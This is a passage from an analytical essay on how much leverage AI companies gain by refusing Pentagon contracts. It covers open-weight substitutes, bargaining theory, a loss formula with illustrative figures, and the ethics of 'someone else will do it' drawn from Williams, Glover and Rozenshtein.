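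Michael would probably have rejected such a step. In September, he gave Vincent and other reporters a reason for having several suppliers that was unrelated to Anthropic's refusal. He said a lone supplier might fail to keep up with the best models, leaving troops with something worse. By that standard, an open model would serve only as a backup.

If every large company refused to work with the Pentagon, they might also publish fewer open models in future, though they could not take back those already published. Large companies make most of the good American open models, including Ergo, Muse Spark Open, Nemotron and gpt-oss. Reflection is a start-up rather than a large company, although Nvidia backs it.

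Sanders and Schneier are still right that no company's refusal could leave the Pentagon without any AI. The Pentagon can download several American open-weight models today and keep them, even if their makers object to its plans. With enough hardware and engineers, it could use them for years to read reports, translate, write code and search archives.

### Whether makers will keep publishing

Some developers have already become more selective about publishing weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but withheld those of Muse Spark when it launched the model in April 2026. Muse Spark Open followed six months later. Alibaba, which has published many of its Qwen models, offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws,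 according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A two-week delay matters little, but a company with the same worry about a stronger model might never publish it.

Governments could also restrict open models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. In July, more than 30 companies formed an alliance to defend access to such models (Kelley, 2026, *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*). The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing powerful models reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

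The US government has reasons both to ban the publication of open-weight models and to allow it. A ban would make it harder for criminals and foreign spies to get a model that can attack software, and the case for one will grow as open models improve. But if a developer refused to supply the Pentagon, a ban would leave it with only the open models already published, which would fall further behind closed models each month.

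The Pentagon could reduce that loss if a company were willing to give it a copy of the weights without releasing them publicly.

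## What a refusal is worth when another supplier exists

Google's withdrawal from Maven did the Pentagon little harm. A sudden refusal by Anthropic in January 2026 could have done a great deal, because the Pentagon had no alternative ready. The harm depended on how easily the Pentagon could get the same thing elsewhere, not on the size of the company, since Google was by far the larger of the two.

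### Power as dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power on this idea in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He objected to calling people or groups powerful without saying over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and argued that it equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants something A controls, and falls as it becomes easier for B to get it elsewhere. An expensive alternative reduces dependence only partly.

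One of his examples is two children who have only each other to play with and take turns deciding what to do. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The child with the new friend can now do without the old one, and slowly starts to get its way more often. Anthropic was in the old friend's position once OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, because the Pentagon then needed Claude less, even though Claude was as good as before.

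A company can also depend on the government. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was small, so the department had only modest power over it as a customer. The government gained far more power by threatening Anthropic's business with everyone else.

Emerson thought lopsided relationships were unstable, because the stronger side tends to use its power and the weaker side then tries to reduce that power. The weaker side can learn to want what the stronger side supplies less, find other sources, give the stronger side more reason to value the relationship, such as status, or join with others so that the stronger side has nowhere else to go. The Pentagon looked for other sources. Emil Michael first became alarmed when Anthropic asked about the Maduro raid, before the company had refused anything, so a supplier may start to lose its leverage as soon as the customer notices it.

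### What an alternative does to a negotiation

Economists have described more exactly how an alternative changes what two sides agree to. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied two parties who take turns making offers. In one model, the parties want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other, because they fear the talks will break down. As the pressure in either model becomes very small, the result approaches the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of what the two sides gain by agreeing.

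Suppose that a supplier and a customer can create a gain of 100 by working together, and that they are equally patient. If they exchange offers quickly, they will split the gain about 50:50. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed that the option to leave and buy from someone else does not change this split if the outside deal is worth less than 50 to the customer. A threat to leave for a deal worth 30 is not credible when staying brings 50. But if the outside deal is worth 70, the supplier has to offer 70 and keeps only 30.

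Let δ be the fraction of a deal's value that remains after the wait for the next offer. The party answering the first offer then gets δ/(1 + δ) of the deal's value or the value of its outside deal, whichever is larger. When δ is close to 1, δ/(1 + δ) is close to one half.

The worth of a refusal also depends on what each side receives during the dispute. The Pentagon had Claude throughout its talks with Anthropic, so it could wait.

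This theory fits the price of a contract better than it fits a ban on autonomous weapons. It assumes that the parties can divide the gain as finely as they like, but a clause is either in the contract or out of it. When the gain can't be divided finely, the theory may not predict a single outcome. Shaked also found that if a party can leave as soon as the other side rejects its offer, the theory allows some outcomes in which the other side believes the threat to leave and some in which it does not. Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum of this kind, and Amodei rejected it.

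### Putting a number on a refusal

Once a supplier has refused outright, its leverage is what the customer loses after taking the best alternative. A simple formula gives a rough measure:

Loss = vT + (1 − q)v(H − T) + K

Here v is what the service is worth to the customer each month, minus its price, and H is the number of months the customer would have used it. T is the number of months the customer goes without any service. q is the substitute's quality, where 1 means as good as the original and 0 means useless. K is the one-off cost of switching, such as retraining staff and rewriting software.

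The first term is the value lost during the gap. The second is what the customer loses by using a worse product for the remaining months. With v = 1, H = 36 and K = 0, the loss in months' worth of service is:

| Quality of substitute (q) | No gap (T = 0) | Seven-month gap (T = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 21.5 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published real ones for the Pentagon, but they show how much the customer's loss depends on the gap in service. With a substitute 90 percent as good as the original, seven months without service nearly triples the loss. A substitute available immediately would cause the same loss if it were 72.5 percent as good.

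Michael expected the whole move away from Claude to take about seven months. The military could go on using Claude during that time, which kept T near zero. If it had used Claude normally for seven months and then a substitute 90 percent as good for the other 29, it would have lost 2.9 months' worth of service, compared with 9.9 after an abrupt withdrawal. By allowing a phase-out, Anthropic gave up most of the pressure it could have created.

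The real K was above zero, since Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven. A customer can also do without the service if it decides that no substitute is worth the trouble. It then loses vH, or 36 months of the service's value, which is therefore the most it can lose from a refusal.

The value of q depends on the job. It is probably close to 1 for summarising reports, but it may have been much lower for finding software flaws when parts of the NSA wanted Mythos. It also changes as companies release new models. If Michael was right that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT, q was above 1 for them, and Anthropic's refusal left them better off.

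The San Bernardino unlock is a special case because the FBI wanted data from one phone, once. Azimuth's exploit produced the same data that Apple's software would have. Because Apple refused, the FBI waited six weeks after Pym's order and had to pay for the tool, but it lost nothing more once the phone was open.

The exploit did not work on the next model of iPhone, however. Apple regained its leverage whenever the FBI seized a phone that no supplier could open. To regain leverage, an AI developer whose customer has moved to a rival has to make something the rival can't match, as Anthropic seems to have done for a time with Mythos.

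### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes only the customer's loss, but a government can make the supplier lose much more. The Pentagon already had a substitute when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A company deciding whether to refuse has to weigh that kind of punishment as well as the lost contract.

Public opinion can help a company that refuses. Anthropic could not stop the Pentagon from switching to OpenAI, but the row over its refusal probably affected the terms the Pentagon got. OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms after protests from the public and its own staff.

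If a company only wants to stay out of the work, the customer's access to another supplier can even help it legally, as it helped Apple under the necessity test in 2016. That access is much worse for a company that wants to change what the customer does.

The formula also treats the substitute as fixed, although other suppliers may refuse too. A joint refusal is the coalition in Emerson's list, for which he gives organised labour as an example. If all the makers of closed models refused, the Pentagon's best alternative would be an open-weight model. With q at 0.6 instead of 0.9, and no gap, its loss would rise from 3.6 to 14.4 months of service.

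Such a coalition is hard to hold together, because a single company that breaks away can take the whole contract. If five companies could each do the work and each independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Companies could improve those odds by agreeing to refuse together, but competitors who agree not to serve a customer may face antitrust claims.

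### "Someone else will do it"

A Google engineer in 2018 could have reasoned that another company would do the Maven work anyway, so Google's withdrawal would change nothing except its own revenue. The philosopher Bernard Williams devised a well-known example of this problem for *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book of opposing essays by him and J. J. C. Smart.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children, and cannot find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he declines, the job will go to a man without his scruples, who would probably advance the research faster.

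A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, seems bound to tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this reasoning left out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make him who he is, and he cannot treat it as one more preference to add to everyone else's.

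In another example, a captain is about to have 20 prisoners shot, and offers to free 19 of them if a visitor kills one. If the visitor refuses, the captain might say he has no alternative but to shoot them all. Williams argues that this would be a lie, because the captain would still be choosing to have them killed. By the same reasoning, OpenAI was responsible for its agreement with the Pentagon, even though Anthropic's refusal gave it the opportunity.

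This argument applies better to people than to companies, because companies have no character to betray. It is more useful for explaining the resignations at Google and OpenAI than for deciding what a board should do about a contract.

A board may find more help in Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay on whether one person's choice makes any difference, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He thinks results should decide whether an act is right, but that people who excuse themselves by saying someone else would do it anyway often overlook some of those results. He also points out that this excuse would cover even a hired killer, since somebody will always take the job.

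He thinks asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help, because the act, fully described, is taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone in that position did so, the result would be the same.

Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons research might find more useful work. He can campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite, and his refusal may make the research slightly less respectable among his colleagues. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to deceive his employer every day, and the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of his life.

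These effects are not always large enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do better to take the job, whereas a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have mattered a lot. Williams likewise thought George was not a public enough figure to set a precedent. Apple and Anthropic were public enough, so the argument from example is stronger for them.

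Glover describes spirals, in which each person's choice makes the next person more likely to choose the same way, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. A refusal could start a spiral of refusals, but the record is mixed. Google's refusal in 2018 did not stop Palantir from taking over Maven, and Google itself agreed to classified work in 2026. Companies that watched the Pentagon punish Anthropic may have become more willing to sign agreements.

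Another of his examples concerns small contributions to a large harm. A hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all of them go hungry again. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, explains the conclusion that each bandit's share is a fraction of the harm, not zero. Elections are different because they have a sharp threshold, and a vote that does not decide the result has no direct effect on who wins.

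A military's access to AI combines these two cases. The military needs only one willing supplier to have a model at all, so a single refusal may not prevent that. But each refusal by a good supplier can make delay, cost and quality a little worse. In the illustrative figures, the customer lost the equivalent of 3.6 months of service even with an instant substitute. A refusal therefore usually makes a difference, though it may be small.

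The benefit of that difference is less certain. A delay gives courts and legislators time to act, but they may not use it. The delay also affects harmless work. Anthropic objected to two uses of Claude, but the ban took it away from staff who were using it to search archives.

A company might refuse only because it does not want to take part. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come to rule the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live this way but doubts the principle, because following it may keep a person's own hands clean while harming others. He recalls a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel uses an onion to pull a wicked woman out of a lake of fire, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers,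 and the onion breaks.

That criticism would be fair if Anthropic's refusal had made matters worse, as George's might. If Anthropic had accepted the "all lawful uses" term, the Pentagon would have had Claude without the two limits. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon got ChatGPT, eventually with some added limits on surveillance. So the refusal probably did a little good on surveillance, but there is no clear sign that it did any on weapons.

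### Companies as a check on government

A broader argument for refusals is that they restrain governments. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein made this argument in his 2018 article "Surveillance Intermediaries", which opens with Apple's fight against the FBI. Surveillance intermediaries are companies that hold people's messages and data, such as Apple, Google and Facebook. American agencies depend on them for much of their surveillance, and Rozenshtein argued that this gives the companies real power to limit it.

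He described several ways companies resist government surveillance. They insist on formal legal process and challenge orders in court, design products such as encrypted phones that make surveillance harder, and campaign to change public opinion and the law. In his view, this resistance helps Congress and the courts supervise the agencies, because a company that contests a secret request may bring it before a judge or the public.

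An AI developer is in a weaker position than these companies. The FBI can't get the emails in a Gmail account from Microsoft, but the Pentagon can ask several developers for a model to analyse data it already has. Anthropic was nonetheless trying to fill a gap in the system Rozenshtein described. Data brokers sell Americans' records willingly, so no intermediary resists when an agency buys them. The developer whose model searches the records may be the only company involved with a reason to object.

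The usual objection to such refusals is that nobody elected these companies. Voters choose a government, which answers to courts and legislators for how it uses its powers, whereas Apple's and Anthropic's managers answer mainly to shareholders. Todd Blanche made a similar objection in April. A company could also refuse for a bad reason, or for a good one that it later abandons, as Google did with its pledge on weapons.

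Rozenshtein took this objection seriously. He thought companies strengthened self-government when they prompted public debate or brought cases to court, but weakened it when they redesigned their products so that agencies could not use their legal powers. On that view, Apple's court case is easier to defend than its encryption. But the encryption also protects iPhone owners from thieves and foreign spies, and Congress could have banned it.

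The democratic objection is strongest when the government has no other supplier. A sole supplier that refuses can in effect veto a government's policy, even one that voters support. When other suppliers are available, the company can only decline to take part, which private businesses in a free country may normally do. The refusal is then easier to justify, but it also restrains the government less, because the government can buy elsewhere.

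When OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, Anthropic lost any veto its refusal might have given it. A government that fears such a veto can usually avoid it by paying for a second supplier before it needs one.
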